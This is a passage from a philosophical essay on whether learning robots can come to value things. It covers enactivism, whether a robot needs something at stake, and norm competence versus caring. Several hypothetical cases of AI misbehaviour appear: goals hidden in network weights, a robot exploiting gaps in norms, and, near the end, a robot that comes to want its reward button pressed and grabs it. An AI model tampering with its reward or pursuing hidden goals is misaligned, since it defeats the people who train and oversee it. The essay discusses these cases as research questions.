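Enactivism, a view of the mind that starts from living bodies, offers a way to develop this thought. An organism has to keep itself going, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others bad. In *Enactivism and Robotic Language Acquisition* (2019), Förster, who worked on Deechee, examines an existing language-learning program for robots and the design of the experiments under five enactivist themes (autonomy, embodiment, emergence, sense-making and experience), and also discusses affect. He finds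 both the program and the design largely compatible with enactivism, with some exceptions. This compatibility falls far short of showing that a cube mattered to the robot. In the same year, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio discussed machines that must keep themselves intact and so would at least have something to lose.

It is unclear how a stake in its own survival would make a robot care about Casey. The robot might respect Casey's mug only because it fears being switched off, which is reward-seeking with a larger penalty. A defender could reply that children start in much the same position. They depend on their caregivers for food and safety, so their caregivers' moods matter to them, and concern for other people may grow out of that dependence. This is plausible for children, but they may also have the inborn drives that Byrnes describes, in which case dependence alone would not be enough.

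It is also hard to decide what counts as a stake. A robot vacuum keeps itself running by returning to its dock when the battery runs low. If this doesn't count as a stake because an engineer wrote the rule, then human hunger might not count either, because evolution supplied it. A better reason to exclude the vacuum is that it resumes unharmed when someone charges its flat battery, whereas starvation destroys the body that produces an animal's hunger. None of the robots that learned from caregivers comes close to meeting that demanding standard.

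Researchers could test this position by giving two groups of robots the same upbringing but requiring the robots in only one group to maintain themselves. If both groups gave up equally large gains to protect Casey's property and corrected other people equally often, having something at stake would be unnecessary for that behaviour. A defender could still insist that the robots with nothing to lose only behaved as if they cared, but then no behaviour could count against the position.

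### Doing without values

Malle and colleagues' standard for norm competence requires less than valuing. When a robot knocks before entering a hospital patient's room, its reason has to be that people follow this norm and demand it of each other, but it does not have to care about privacy for its own sake. The patient may not mind whether it does, and mainly wants the robot to knock.

Such competence also has the practical advantage that people can check much of it. Anyone could read Baxter's rules and correct a wrong one, whereas people may discover a goal hidden in a network's weights only when the surroundings change, as happened with the coin. Yudkowsky similarly thinks, in his essay, that it would be foolish to build an AI that tests its limits by misbehaving until someone punishes it, as children do, when it could ask what the limits are.

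A robot's competence at following norms is least reassuring in situations the norms don't cover, as with the diary that Casey left open on the table. A robot with a strong goal of its own might even look for such situations.

Supporters of norm competence could respond by adding broader norms, such as one about privacy, and by having the robot ask when it is unsure. They could also point out that a robot which acts because Casey expects something of it is already attending to Casey, not only to a list of rules. Long trials in real homes would test whether norm competence is enough. It would be working if each new norm removed a whole class of failures, but it would not be enough if every household kept producing harmful cases that no norm had covered and that a considerate guest would have handled well.

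### Disputes about the word "value"

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on how every robot behaved. A robot might keep Casey's mug safe for years without praise, even when this interfered with its other goals. For Turner, this lasting goal could be a value produced by training. Someone who thinks that valuing requires having something to lose would not call it a value. Both would expect the robot to behave the same way, so the choice of word would not help Casey decide whether to trust it with the mug.

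"Reward" is similarly ambiguous. Slides by de Font Reaulx from 2026 describe two opposing demands on whatever serves as reward in people. It should be a signal that updates what we do and is simple enough to be innate, but it should also be something of basic value that we try to achieve. Turner's essay accepts the first role and denies that reward automatically fills the second. A critic who uses "reward" to mean whatever a person ultimately wants could agree with Turner about how the learning works and still say that people pursue reward.

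Turner and Byrnes predict different behavior from a robot with a reward button. Turner expects that a clever robot that has learned to put trash away will leave the button alone. Byrnes expects that a robot that can see people press the button will come to want them to press it, and will eventually grab it. They may partly have different learners in mind, since Turner's note limits his essay to model-free methods and Byrnes discusses agents that plan with a model of the world. Still, researchers could test the predictions by training both kinds of robot on the same household rules, letting them see the button at work, and leaving them alone with it while they continue to learn.
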